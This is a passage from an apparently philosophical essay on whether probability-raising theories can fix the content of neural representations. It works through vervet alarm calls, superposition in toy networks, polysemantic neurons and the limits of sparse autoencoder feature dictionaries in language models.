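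The second objection is the most important for the trivialization problem. Dividing the near cause into many patterns does not help if we can rejoin them with "or", as we could with the ten variants of the lookout's retinal pattern. Schulte needs the naturalness rule to prevent this. Dretske's appeal to learning does not clearly avoid the difficulty either. Garson says that the rat's mechanism has the function of responding to whatever stimuli the rat learns to use. But "a stimulus that the rat has learned to use is present" is itself a condition of the rat's senses, and is true every time the state occurs in the normal way.

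Balthazar argues that the near cause need not even be disjunctive. He describes a simple mechanism that detects white surfaces by treating the brightest region in view as white. Suppose a white surface reflects all the light that falls on it and a grey one beside it reflects half. With illumination of 6 units, the eye receives 6 units from the white surface and 3 from the grey one. If the illumination halves, it receives 3 and 1.5. The white surface is still the brightest, so it still looks white. The incoming light therefore has a brightest region every time, just as the white surface is present every time.

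If we shade the white surface and shine a strong light on the grey one, so that the eye receives 3 units from the white surface and 4.5 from the grey one, the grey surface looks white. The state follows the pattern of light even when that pattern does not match the colour of the surface.

Real visual systems are far more complicated, but the argument also applies to them. A mechanism that works only from the light reaching the eye must respond to some property of that light. Constancy makes this property more complicated than a single retinal image, but cannot remove it. Schulte could reply that a surface colour is more natural than a relation between regions of light. Balthazar answers that a surface's colour often depends on relations too, such as the differences between the energy levels of its electrons.

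Shea's (2018) theory can exclude retinal states as content without a constancy mechanism. The state of the lookout's retina explains why hiding is beneficial only because that state is linked with eagles, however many retinal patterns there are. Appealing to function does more to solve the distality problem if we consider what a response achieves rather than what triggers it. The remaining choice, between "eagle" and "dangerous flying animal", is a form of Garson's vertical problem, since both describe the same bird.

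### What probability raising still does

In Shea's theories, probability raising is one of several necessary conditions, and it rules out some candidate contents. In the third row of the table of gains, the call does not raise the probability of an eagle, and a vervet that relies on it does much worse than one that always hides, so selection could not have favoured heeding the call. The requirement also excludes conditions that matter to the animal but that the signal does not track, such as the absence of a snake in the bush. As with Millikan's threshold, the correlation only has to be strong enough to explain why animals came to use the signal.

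But the choice between the conditions that pass now depends on which correlation made the response worthwhile, not on probability-raising. If we measure by the difference, the call raises the probability of "eagle or vulture" more than that of "eagle", but this does not count in favour of the disjunction.

The rise in probability can even lie entirely in the past. Stegmann describes an animal that learns to expect food when it notices a certain smell. If the smell stops predicting food, the animal will go on expecting it for a while, and its predictions will be false. If every eagle left the vervets' valley tomorrow, the call would no longer raise the probability of an eagle there. A theory that ties content to present probabilities implies that the call would stop being about eagles, but if content depends on the history of the response, the call would still mean that an eagle is near, and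 every call would be a false alarm.

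## Neurons and directions that respond to several things

The function of the vervets' call is a reason to take its content to be "eagle" rather than "vulture", because a monkey gains nothing by hiding from a vulture. But a single unit in an artificial neural network often responds to several things that have no obvious connection and all matter to the network's task.

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, often called neurons. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from the previous layer and outputs a number, its *activation*. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, use *feature* for a property of the input that a network tracks.

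Many units respond to more than one feature. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites some units that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, an image classifier. One responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars. Another responded to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds, and a third to hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers. A unit that responds to several apparently unrelated features is called *polysemantic*.

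### Why units mix features

A unit can mix features even when its layer has room to keep them apart. Hacohen and Vishne (2024), in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, give a simple example with two neurons whose activity depends on two features, X and Y:

n₁ = ½X + ½Y

n₂ = ½X − ½Y

Together the two neurons give the values of X and Y exactly, since n₁ + n₂ = X and n₁ − n₂ = Y, but neither neuron alone gives either value. If we plot the two activations as a point on a plane, changing X moves the point along one diagonal and changing Y moves it along the other. These two directions are at right angles, and neither lies along the axis of a single neuron. If we take directions rather than neurons as the vehicles of content, each vehicle responds to only one feature.

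*Superposition* is a second source of mixing, and changing the axes cannot remove it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines it as the linear representation of many more than n features by a layer with n dimensions. A space with n dimensions can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, they cause *interference*, in which the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others.

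In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

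The way these networks produce their output explains the change. Let Wᵢ be the direction for feature i, Iᵢ its importance and bᵢ its *bias*, a constant that training can adjust. Each output passes through a function called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For inputs in which exactly one feature is present, at full strength, the error is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)².

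The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is the loss from interference between them. If two directions are more than 90 degrees apart, their product Wᵢ · Wⱼ is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, so it adds no loss. A negative bias removes small positive overlaps in the same way. Without the ReLU, representing an extra feature always adds at least as much loss through interference as it removes from the first sum. Extra features can reduce the total loss in a network with the ReLU if they are rare enough that two seldom occur together.

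### Five features in two dimensions

A simplified pentagon lets us calculate what such a direction indicates. Suppose there are five independent features, each either present or absent, and each present 5% of the time. None is present 77% of the time, exactly one 20% of the time, and two or more about 2% of the time. Their directions are 72 degrees apart, so the products of the first direction with all five are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. If xᵢ is 1 when feature i is present and 0 when it is absent, the reading along the first direction is

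x₁ + 0.309 (x₂ + x₅) − 0.809 (x₃ + x₄).

Features 2 and 5 are the neighbours of feature 1 on the pentagon. The next table shows how readings in different ranges change the probabilities.

| Condition | Prior | Reading above 0.2 | Reading from 0.2 to 0.6 | Reading above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 5% | 35.3% | 0.6% | 95.5% |
| Feature 2 (same for 5) | 5% | 35.1% | 50.0% | 9.3% |
| Feature 3 (same for 4) | 5% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
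| Features 2 and 5 together | 0.25% | 1.8% | 0% | 4.8% |
| At least one of 1, 2 and 5 | 14.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A single neighbour gives a reading of 0.309. Since the two neighbours are each as common as feature 1, nearly two-thirds of readings above 0.2 occur without feature 1. One neighbour alone cannot produce a reading above 0.6, but the two together give 0.618, and their co-occurrence accounts for almost all of the remaining increase in their probability. It also makes the version of maximal raising that uses likelihoods wrongly select "features 2 and 5 are both present" over "feature 1 is present", because the probability of a reading above 0.6 is 0.907 if both neighbours are present and 0.903 if feature 1 is.

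With a cutoff of 0.7, the probability of each neighbour returns to 5% and feature 1 is certain to be present. The signal then meets even Dretske's requirement, although it misses feature 1 about a tenth of the time, mostly when feature 3 or 4 is also present. The cutoff works this well only because each feature is either fully present or absent. In the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, a feature that is present can have any strength between 0 and 1, so a reading of 0.3 could come from a weak feature 1 or a strong neighbour. A cutoff of 0.7 would still exclude the neighbours, but it would also miss feature 1 whenever that feature appeared alone with a strength below 0.7.

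### How far large models fit the picture

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and later reviewers have stayed cautious. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis, not an established fact, and points out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. The example with X and Y shows why, since both neurons mix two features even though the layer has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists further causes of mixing, such as accidental overlap in networks with enough neurons, redundancy from training methods that randomly switch units off, and features that often occur together in the data. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares superposition to the caloric theory of heat, which was useful but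 turned out to be false.

Language models have to distinguish more than 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) compared the vectors that the final layer assigns to tokens in four families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters. They concluded that all four families are in strong superposition, which means that the models represent every feature but the representations overlap. The average squared overlap between vectors was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, as their toy model predicted.

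This is good evidence that a model can use many more directions than it has dimensions. But it treats each token as a feature and concerns only the output weights, while philosophers and interpretability researchers are mostly interested in features such as "the text is sarcastic". Two random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the scaling does not show that training arranged the vectors better than chance. A network also may not represent everything it could. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), narrow toy networks gave substantial vectors to some features and almost none to the rest, even though all the features had the same statistics. Wider networks represented all of the features.

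In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) still describe the evidence for superposition in language models as indirect. They say it rests mainly on the success of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks used to find interpretable directions in activations. The pentagon is therefore a plausible model of how large networks work, but it should not be taken as a description of any particular unit.

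### Whether mixed units make matters worse

On the simplest probability-raising account, mixed units do not worsen the trivialization problem, because the number of contents is already as large as it can be. Any signal raises the probability of half the propositions whose probability it changes, whether it comes from a unit that responds only to wild boars or from one that also responds to lipstick.

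Choosing the most probable proposition is easy for the vervets' call, which gives an eagle a probability of 0.657 and a vulture 0.224. For a reading above 0.2, the top candidates are almost tied, with feature 1 at 35.3% and each neighbour at 35.1%. If feature 2 were present 5.1% of the time instead of 5%, it would have a higher posterior than feature 1. The likelihoods are nearly as close, at 0.912 for feature 1 and 0.907 for each neighbour. A sensible theory would not let the content of a state depend on differences this small.

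Part of this flatness comes from combining different readings into one signal. In the table, a reading from 0.2 to 0.6 is strong evidence against feature 1, and a reading above 0.6 is strong evidence for it. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) argues against assigning a concept to an entire neuron, and its title suggests assigning concepts to ranges of activation instead. In the pentagon, using ranges helps separate feature 1 from its neighbours but does not separate the neighbours from each other, since each has a probability of exactly 50% in the lower range.

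Mixed units also make the leading candidates harder to unite. "Eagle or vulture" is equivalent to "a large soaring bird" in the vervets' territory, but no natural kind includes lipsticks and wild boars and little else. Superposition would explain this, because features that rarely occur together can share dimensions with little interference. Martínez argued that a sender with limited capacity does best to report on natural clusters of properties. The pentagon suggests that limited capacity can also have the opposite effect on individual units. Each feature may be a natural cluster, but the most efficient way to fit them all in is to let unrelated ones share dimensions.

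Restricting content to natural kinds would exclude "lipstick or wild boar". But it would also seem to select "wild boar" over "lipstick" because boars are a species and lipstick is an artefact, which is a poor reason to think the unit represents boars. A looser definition would not clearly help. According to Artiga and Sebastián, Rupert counts as natural any kind that is interesting and useful to a successful science, provided the science does not itself appeal to representation. Lipstick might qualify on that definition, which would again leave the unit with two candidate contents.

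Some mixed units are less strange than this one. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) argue in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that language models often seem to mix concepts when they are responding to a word. For example, a neuron that is active for both lenders and riversides may be responding to the word "bank". Using 407 words with several meanings, they compared sentence pairs in which the same word had different meanings with pairs in which different words had the same meaning. In all nine models they tested, shared words produced more similar activations than shared meanings. In the largest, with 70 billion parameters, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning, on a scale where identical patterns score 1.

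In these cases, the two distant candidates share a single nearer cause, so "the word 'bank'" replaces "a lender or a riverside" as the candidate content. This turns the disjunction problem into a distality problem, and a theory that favours near causes would at least give a single answer. But when Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for shared words in the small model GPT-2, they reclassified only between 6.5% and 10.4% of the neurons that a standard measure had flagged as polysemantic. They consider this a lower bound, but it leaves most of the flagged neurons unexplained.

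Neighbouring directions can also belong to related features. In the pentagon the features are independent, so one neighbour's presence is no evidence of feature 1. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a network in which the words that interfered with "Christmas" were related to it. This interference improved the network's reconstruction of "Christmas" in 81% of the samples containing the word. When the related words appeared without "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false positive. Both independent and related features can overlap in small networks, so how much superposition worsens the trivialization problem depends on which features do.

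### Three readings of a mixed unit

Suppose the unit that responds to lipstick and wild boars is highly active, and the picture shows only a lipstick. There are at least three ways to describe its content:

- It has one *disjunctive* content, "there is a lipstick or a wild boar", which is true.
- It has *several* contents, like the word "bank", and is right if "lipstick" is the one that applies here.
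- It has one content, perhaps "there is a wild boar", and its response to the lipstick is *interference*, so it is wrong.

Probability raising fits the disjunctive interpretation best. In the pentagon, any reading above 0.2 makes it certain that at least one of features 1, 2 and 5 is present, so this disjunction meets Dretske's requirement at every range in the table. But later layers have to treat the features differently. If a classifier correctly labels one picture "lipstick" and another "wild boar", detecting that each contains one or the other does not explain its success.

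On the ambiguity reading, something must determine which content applies on each occasion, and the rest of the layer often can. Suppose one neuron in the pentagon lies along the first direction and the other lies at right angles to it. Feature 1 alone gives activations of (1, 0), and feature 2 alone gives (0.309, 0.951). If features can vary in strength, an activation of 0.309 in the first neuron could come from a weak feature 1 or a full-strength feature 2. The second neuron's activation distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 in the first and 0.951 in the second. Similarly, the rest of a sentence determines whether "bank" means a lender or a riverside.

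Hacohen and Vishne describe cases where one state has several contents at once, which is stronger than ambiguity. Their main example is a 2013 experiment by Mante and colleagues. Two macaques watched moving red and green dots, and a cue indicated whether to report the main direction of movement or the main colour. Most of the recorded prefrontal neurons responded to a mixture of movement, colour, the cue and the animal's choice. But movement and colour corresponded to roughly perpendicular directions in the activity of the whole population, and both could be read from the same activity in the same trials. The feature the monkeys were supposed to ignore still slightly affected their answers, so we cannot dismiss it as unused.

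Hacohen and Vishne conclude that the same neural state represents both movement and colour. They also hold that representation is exclusive, meaning that it links a vehicle with one content as opposed to others. On their view, no natural fact can select that content from several, so researchers' explanatory interests must help determine it. They apply this view only to representations as neuroscientists describe them, and leave open whether thoughts have content independently of anyone's interests.

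One can resist the conclusion by counting the population's position along each direction as a separate vehicle, which gives two vehicles with one content each. Hacohen and Vishne note that when directions are perpendicular, a population can misrepresent one feature while representing another correctly, and this independence is a good reason to count two representations. They would answer that both directions involve the same neurons, so the physical vehicle is the same. The dispute is over whether a vehicle has to be a separate piece of matter. Superposition makes it harder to count directions as separate vehicles, because they are no longer independent. When feature 2 is present, it shifts the reading for feature 1.

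### Using function to choose between the readings

Shea's test picks out the correlations that explain why a system succeeds. If the image classifier uses its mixed unit to recognise both lipsticks and boars, breaking the unit's link with either would make the classifier worse at recognising that one. The vulture case was different, because a vervet gains slightly if the call loses its link with vultures. Function therefore gives no reason to treat one of the unit's two responses as an error, and supports the view that the unit has several contents.

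The function of a direction in the pentagon supports treating its response to neighbouring features as interference. Training rewards the network for using the first reading to reconstruct feature 1. If a neighbour alone produces a positive output for feature 1, that output adds to the second sum in the error formula, so the network would do better without the overlap. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) gives an example using a toy network, based on a design by Olah and colleagues, in which some weights are useful and others are by-products of superposition. The paper ranks the weights by importance and sets the lowest-ranked ones to zero. When the right number of weights were removed, the network made smaller errors than it did intact.

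There is some evidence that large models also respond differently to certain directions. In theory, a network that computes with features in superposition has to suppress interference without suppressing the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for this selective suppression in six language models. They found candidate feature directions by averaging the differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then pushed the activations in an early layer along one of these directions, or along a mixture of two, and measured the effect near the end of the network. Small pushes had little effect, as if later layers corrected them. Pushes along a mixture had to be larger to have a substantial effect than they would if only their size mattered. Random directions did not show this pattern.

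To measure the difference, they assumed that the effect of a push with components u and v along two equally sensitive directions depends on |u|ᵖ + |v|ᵖ. If p is 2, this is the squared length of the push, so a mixture has the same effect as a pure direction of the same length. A rule with p = 2 cannot single out more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it cannot protect all the features that superposition requires. The researchers measured a p of about 2.3, which implies that an equal mixture has to go only about 5% further than a pure direction to have the same effect. This difference is small, but it appeared in all six models. We would expect it if the directions had contents and the mixtures were noise, but the researchers had no independent way to check that their candidate directions were the models' real features.

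The interference reading is easiest to defend in a toy network because the designers chose the features. In other networks, we need a reason to count "cat" and "car" as features but not "cat or car". Elhage and colleagues discuss several definitions and tentatively favour counting a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to it. They suggest that a network with superposition is a noisy simulation of such a larger network. This is very similar to Birch's proposal that a signal's content is the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium. In both cases, the content is what the signal would indicate if there were enough signals for each property or state to have its own, and a departure from that counts as an error. Both proposals also need to pick out a single content for each signal. If different large networks devoted their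 neurons to different properties, the content of the smaller network's directions would be indeterminate.

### Ambiguous and redundant representations

Maximal raising allows only one of the three readings in each case, whatever the unit does. Artiga and Sebastián's objection about ambiguous and redundant representations therefore applies to networks too.

Artiga and Sebastián use colour vision as their example of ambiguity. The human eye has three types of cone cell, each responding to a broad range of wavelengths, so two surfaces that reflect different mixtures of light can produce the same response in the cones and the same state in the visual cortex. If one surface colour is even slightly more likely to produce that state, Usher's first inequality implies that the state represents only that colour, even if the other is the second most common colour in the environment. If the two are equally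 likely to produce the state, neither satisfies the inequality, so the state represents neither. They think that the state represents one colour *or* the other, so the case counts equally against a theory that rules out disjunctive contents.

Redundancy conflicts with the second inequality. Suppose you can both see and hear where a ball is going. A state in your visual cortex and a state in your auditory cortex both seem to represent its path. But if the path is more probable given the visual state than given the auditory state, the auditory state does not represent it on Usher's theory. Some psychologists think that infants learn better when sight and hearing provide the same information. Artiga and Sebastián argue that experiments should decide whether this is true, and that a definition of representation should not rule it out in advance.

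Rupert anticipated the first half of the objection. He allows a state to have a disjunctive content if two or more kinds are about equally effective in producing it and all other kinds are far less effective. Under this rule, a reading above 0.2 in the pentagon represents "feature 1, 2 or 5", since their likelihoods are all about 0.91, while those of features 3 and 4 are below 0.01. A reading above 0.6 represents feature 1 alone, because the likelihoods of features 2 and 5 each fall to 0.09.

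These results are sensible if we know only the probabilities. Artiga and Sebastián reply that equal probabilities can also result from regular mistakes. The predator that avoids droneflies as often as bees keeps confusing one insect with the other, and has not acquired an ambiguous representation. Mixed units support their reply. The unit in the image classifier and the direction in the pentagon could have the same likelihoods for their respective features, although the unit's response helps the network with two tasks and the direction's includes interference that harms it. Rupert's rule would treat both as disjunctive. It would also miss ambiguous units that respond to one of their features much more reliably than to another.

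Features that a network spreads over several units raise the objection about redundancy. In the pentagon example, we can count each of the two neurons as active when its activation is above 0.2. Feature 2 then has a probability of 35.1% when the first neuron is active and 52.6% when the second is. Feature 3 has a probability of 0.2% when the first is active and 50.1% when the second is. If we apply Usher's two inequalities with only the five features as candidates, the first neuron represents feature 1 and the second represents feature 2. Feature 3 is most probable when the second neuron is active, but that neuron is more likely to be active with feature 2 than with feature 3, so neither neuron represents feature 3. Neither represents features 4 or 5 either. Yet the network can recover all five features well enough from both neurons together.

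Treating directions as the vehicles removes this problem. By symmetry, a reading above 0.6 along any feature's own direction gives that feature a probability of 95.5%, and the same reading along any of the other four directions gives it a much lower one. But a network may carry the same feature through several layers, each with its own direction for it. Under the second inequality, only the layer with the highest posterior can then represent the feature, even if later layers depend on the other copies.

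## Whether feature dictionaries restore definite content

Interpretability researchers want to know what a network detects and where in the network the information is. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* uses the philosophical distinction between contents and vehicles to separate these questions. A neuron that responds to both lipstick and wild boars may be the wrong vehicle. If the neuron is only a place where several directions overlap, a method that finds those directions might give each a single content. A popular method is the *sparse autoencoder*, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

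### Training a dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran 500 million tokens of text through the language model Gemma-2-2B and trained autoencoders on the activations of one layer. For each token, that layer produces a list of 2,304 numbers, x. The autoencoder has two parts:

- The *encoder* calculates an activation for each of 73,728 dictionary items. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in x, adds a constant and sets low results to zero. In symbols, z = f(Wx + b).
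- The *decoder* has a direction for each item. It multiplies each direction by the item's activation and adds up the results to reconstruct the original numbers: x̂ = Dz + c.

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The squared length is the reconstruction error. The sum of activations is a penalty that discourages the autoencoder from using many items at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. *TopK* autoencoders have no such penalty and instead keep the k largest activations for each token and set the rest to zero.

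Nothing in this formula refers to what the text is about. The result is a list of unnamed directions, and someone still has to work out what each one represents.

### Labels and probability raising

To label an item, Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 passages that activated it most strongly and asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to describe briefly what they had in common, such as "sentiment terms". This resembles maximal raising. A good label must be true of those passages, so its posterior is high. It must also be fairly rare in other text, so its prior is low. "Contains words" would be a useless label because it is true of nearly all text.

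The strongest activations can be misleading, however. In the pentagon of five features, the highest reading along the first direction is 1.618, which occurs only when features 1, 2 and 5 are present and the other two are absent. This happens in about 113 of every million inputs. Someone who labelled the direction from its top 15 examples would find all three features in every one, and might conclude that the direction represents their combination.

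Researchers therefore test labels on other passages. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 passages that activated the item at various strengths and 50 that did not activate it. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini predicted from the label alone which passages activated the item, and the label's score was the proportion of correct predictions. Let R be the item's being active and X the condition that the label describes. If the predictor applies the label without mistakes, and the passages are typical of their kind, the expected score is

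½ P(X | R) + ½ P(not-X | not-R) = ½ + ½ [P(X | R) − P(X | not-R)].

A label therefore beats guessing only if R raises the probability of its condition. The difference in brackets equals the posterior minus the prior, divided by P(not-R). Since P(not-R) is the same for every label of a given item, the best-scoring label is the one whose condition has the greatest posterior minus prior. Roche and Sober showed that this version of maximal raising always favours near causes.

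An older method, *simulation*, predicts the item's activation on each token and correlates the predictions with the actual activations. The next table applies both methods to the vervets' call, as if it were a dictionary item.

| Label | Expected score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Eagle | 82% | 0.72 |
| Eagle, and the coin landed heads | 66% | 0.49 |
| Eagle or vulture | 89% | 0.66 |
| Retinal pattern | 96% | 0.93 |

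The prediction score ranks "eagle or vulture" above "eagle", and the correlation reverses that order, but both rank the retinal pattern first. The labelling model generates only a few descriptions, all of which make sense to an English speaker, which resembles a restriction to natural kinds. But this restriction comes from the labelling model, not from the network under study.

### Splitting and absorption

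If there were a single correct dictionary, a good label would at least give each item a definite content. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether there is one. They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and made of indivisible units.

They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items, and inserted items from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. They compared items by the *cosine similarity* of their decoder directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Adding items that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. For example, the dictionary of 1,536 items had one for the phrase "make sure", but the dictionary of 768 had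 nothing similar.

Larger dictionaries are more complete, but many of their items are less basic. Suppose a layer represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six items can represent a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". The sparsity penalty favours a dictionary of nine items, one for each combination, because only "blue square" needs to be active.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their dictionaries. It broke down an item for Albert Einstein into items for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of an item's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the item's label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions,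 so these breakdowns leave out a good deal.

Dictionary size reintroduces disjunctions and conjunctions, this time in the vehicle. A small dictionary may have one item for several things that a larger dictionary separates (a disjunction), and a larger dictionary may have one item for a combination that a smaller dictionary describes with several items (a conjunction).

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a more troublesome effect in *A is for Absorption*. If one feature entails another, the item for the general feature can fail to activate when the specific feature is present. They call this *absorption* because the specific item takes over the general one's role.

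For example, the token "short" starts with S. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" correspond to directions of length 1 at right angles. An autoencoder can represent the token by activating one item for each direction at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. Or it can activate a single item that points halfway between them at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the single item. The "starts with S" item then responds to other tokens that start with S, but not to "short".

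Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in a published dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. One item seemed to detect words starting with S but was inactive for "short", while a separate item was active for variants of that word. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

They also measured the *precision* and *recall* with which items tracked first letters. An item's precision for "starts with S" is the posterior of that condition when the item is active, and its recall is what earlier sections called the likelihood. Dictionaries with few active items per token tended to have high precision and low recall, and dictionaries with many tended to have the reverse. None performed as well as a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations to recognise first letters.

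Absorption creates two candidate contents for the same item. If its content depends on when it is active, "starts with S but isn't 'short'" fits better, but if its content depends on what its decoder direction contributes to the reconstruction, "starts with S" does. Calling its inactivity on "short" a failure assumes that the decoder direction's contribution determines its content.

### Dictionaries from different starting points

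A number called the *seed* determines the random weights from which training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with different seeds on the same layer of the model Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 items, and both saw the same data in the same order. They paired items across the two autoencoders, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, to make the paired directions as similar as possible. They counted an item as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of items were shared. Between two dictionaries of about 131,000 items for the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

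Even across nine dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of the items in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these items still had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, but the item paired with it in another dictionary pointed in an almost unrelated direction.

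The training method affects this result. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had reported that training was robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose used TopK autoencoders, and found more overlap between runs when they used a sparsity penalty instead. Overlap also increased with longer training but decreased in larger dictionaries.

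The most encouraging recent evidence comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 items, and measured how often each item in one dictionary had a close match in the others. On average, an item had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Roughly 52% of items were *stable*, with a match in at least 95% of the others, and 10% were *unstable*, with a match in 5% or fewer. These figures are not directly comparable with the 42%, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and compared only decoder directions.

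Switching off randomly chosen stable items damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. The researchers switched off more unstable items because these were active less often. Labels for unstable items contained the word "substring" more often than labels for stable items did (38.9% against 11.3%) and the word "phrase" less often (4.1% against 32.0%).

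The unstable items together occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, although each run divided it differently, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but items for the 20 in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. The plane might then be a better vehicle than any direction within it. This would suit the days of the week, since other researchers have found that GPT-2's activations for them form a circle.

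### Random controls

If interpretable items showed that a network had learned to represent something, an untrained network should not have many. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. They scored each item's label by asking a language model to judge from it whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activated the item. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, labels for the trained and random networks had similar scores. Scores were near chance when they fed the trained network noise in place of its usual input for each token.

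However, the items themselves differed in a way that a high label score alone does not show. In the random networks, they were mostly active for one token or a few. In the trained networks, they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract features.

This result fits the distinction between natural information and representational content. If an item in a random network is active only for the token "Paris", its activity makes it certain that the token is "Paris", so the item carries information about the token by any of the definitions that began with Dretske. But a random network does no task well, so this correlation cannot explain any success, and on a theory like Shea's the item represents nothing.

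Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. In one version, they gave each item a random decoder direction and kept its cosine similarity with that starting direction at 0.8 or above during training. The labels for these items had an average score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 after ordinary training. With another type of autoencoder, the restricted version explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for the ordinary version.

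This control is only partly random. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, and training can point that component anywhere. When the researchers froze the decoder directions completely, the explained variance fell to 58%. The learned directions therefore matter for reconstruction, but good labels do not show that training has found the features the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

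They also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. But the TopK type recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%.

### A choice of vehicle

If several dictionaries reconstruct the same activations about equally well, we have to choose a vehicle before we can ask about its content. This problem did not arise for the vervets, because each call is a separate event to which other monkeys respond, whereas a layer's activations are not already divided into separate signals. We therefore have to decide how to divide the signal as well as the conditions it might be about, which earlier sections discussed.

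Suppose the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes are equally common, and the network receives a blue square. In the six-item dictionary, the activity of the "blue" item makes it certain that the object is blue but leaves the probability that it is square at 1/3. In the nine-item dictionary, the activity of the "blue square" item makes both certain. The network's activations are the same in both cases, so whether an item carries information about shape depends on which dictionary we use.

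One response, which Mallory argues for in *Formats of representation in large language models*, is that networks may contain several vehicles and formats of representation, so we should not look for just one. The network might then represent "blue", "square" and "blue square" at once. This is reasonable if there are independent grounds for each vehicle. Without them, the number of representations would grow whenever someone trained another dictionary, and the trivialization problem would return. Paulo and Belrose conclude more modestly that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activations rather than a list of the features it really uses.

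Defenders of dictionaries can reply that we should count only items that recur across training runs or that affect what the network does. Results from Gerasimov and colleagues support this reply. When they trained autoencoders on a random version of GPT-2, the proportion of stable items fell sharply, although labels could still score highly. Stability therefore distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than labels do. They also pooled items from several runs and built a new dictionary from the ones that recurred most. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary.

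But stability across seeds does not determine how large the dictionary should be. The 96 autoencoders all had the same number of items and the same limit on how many could be active. Every small dictionary could contain "blue" and "square" while every large one contained "blue square", and all three items would count as stable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that an autoencoder can perform well without having reproducible features.

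Stability also does not narrow down an item's content once we have chosen the item. An item that recurs in every run raises the probability of countless conditions each time. To choose among these conditions, we have to ask which matters to what the network does.

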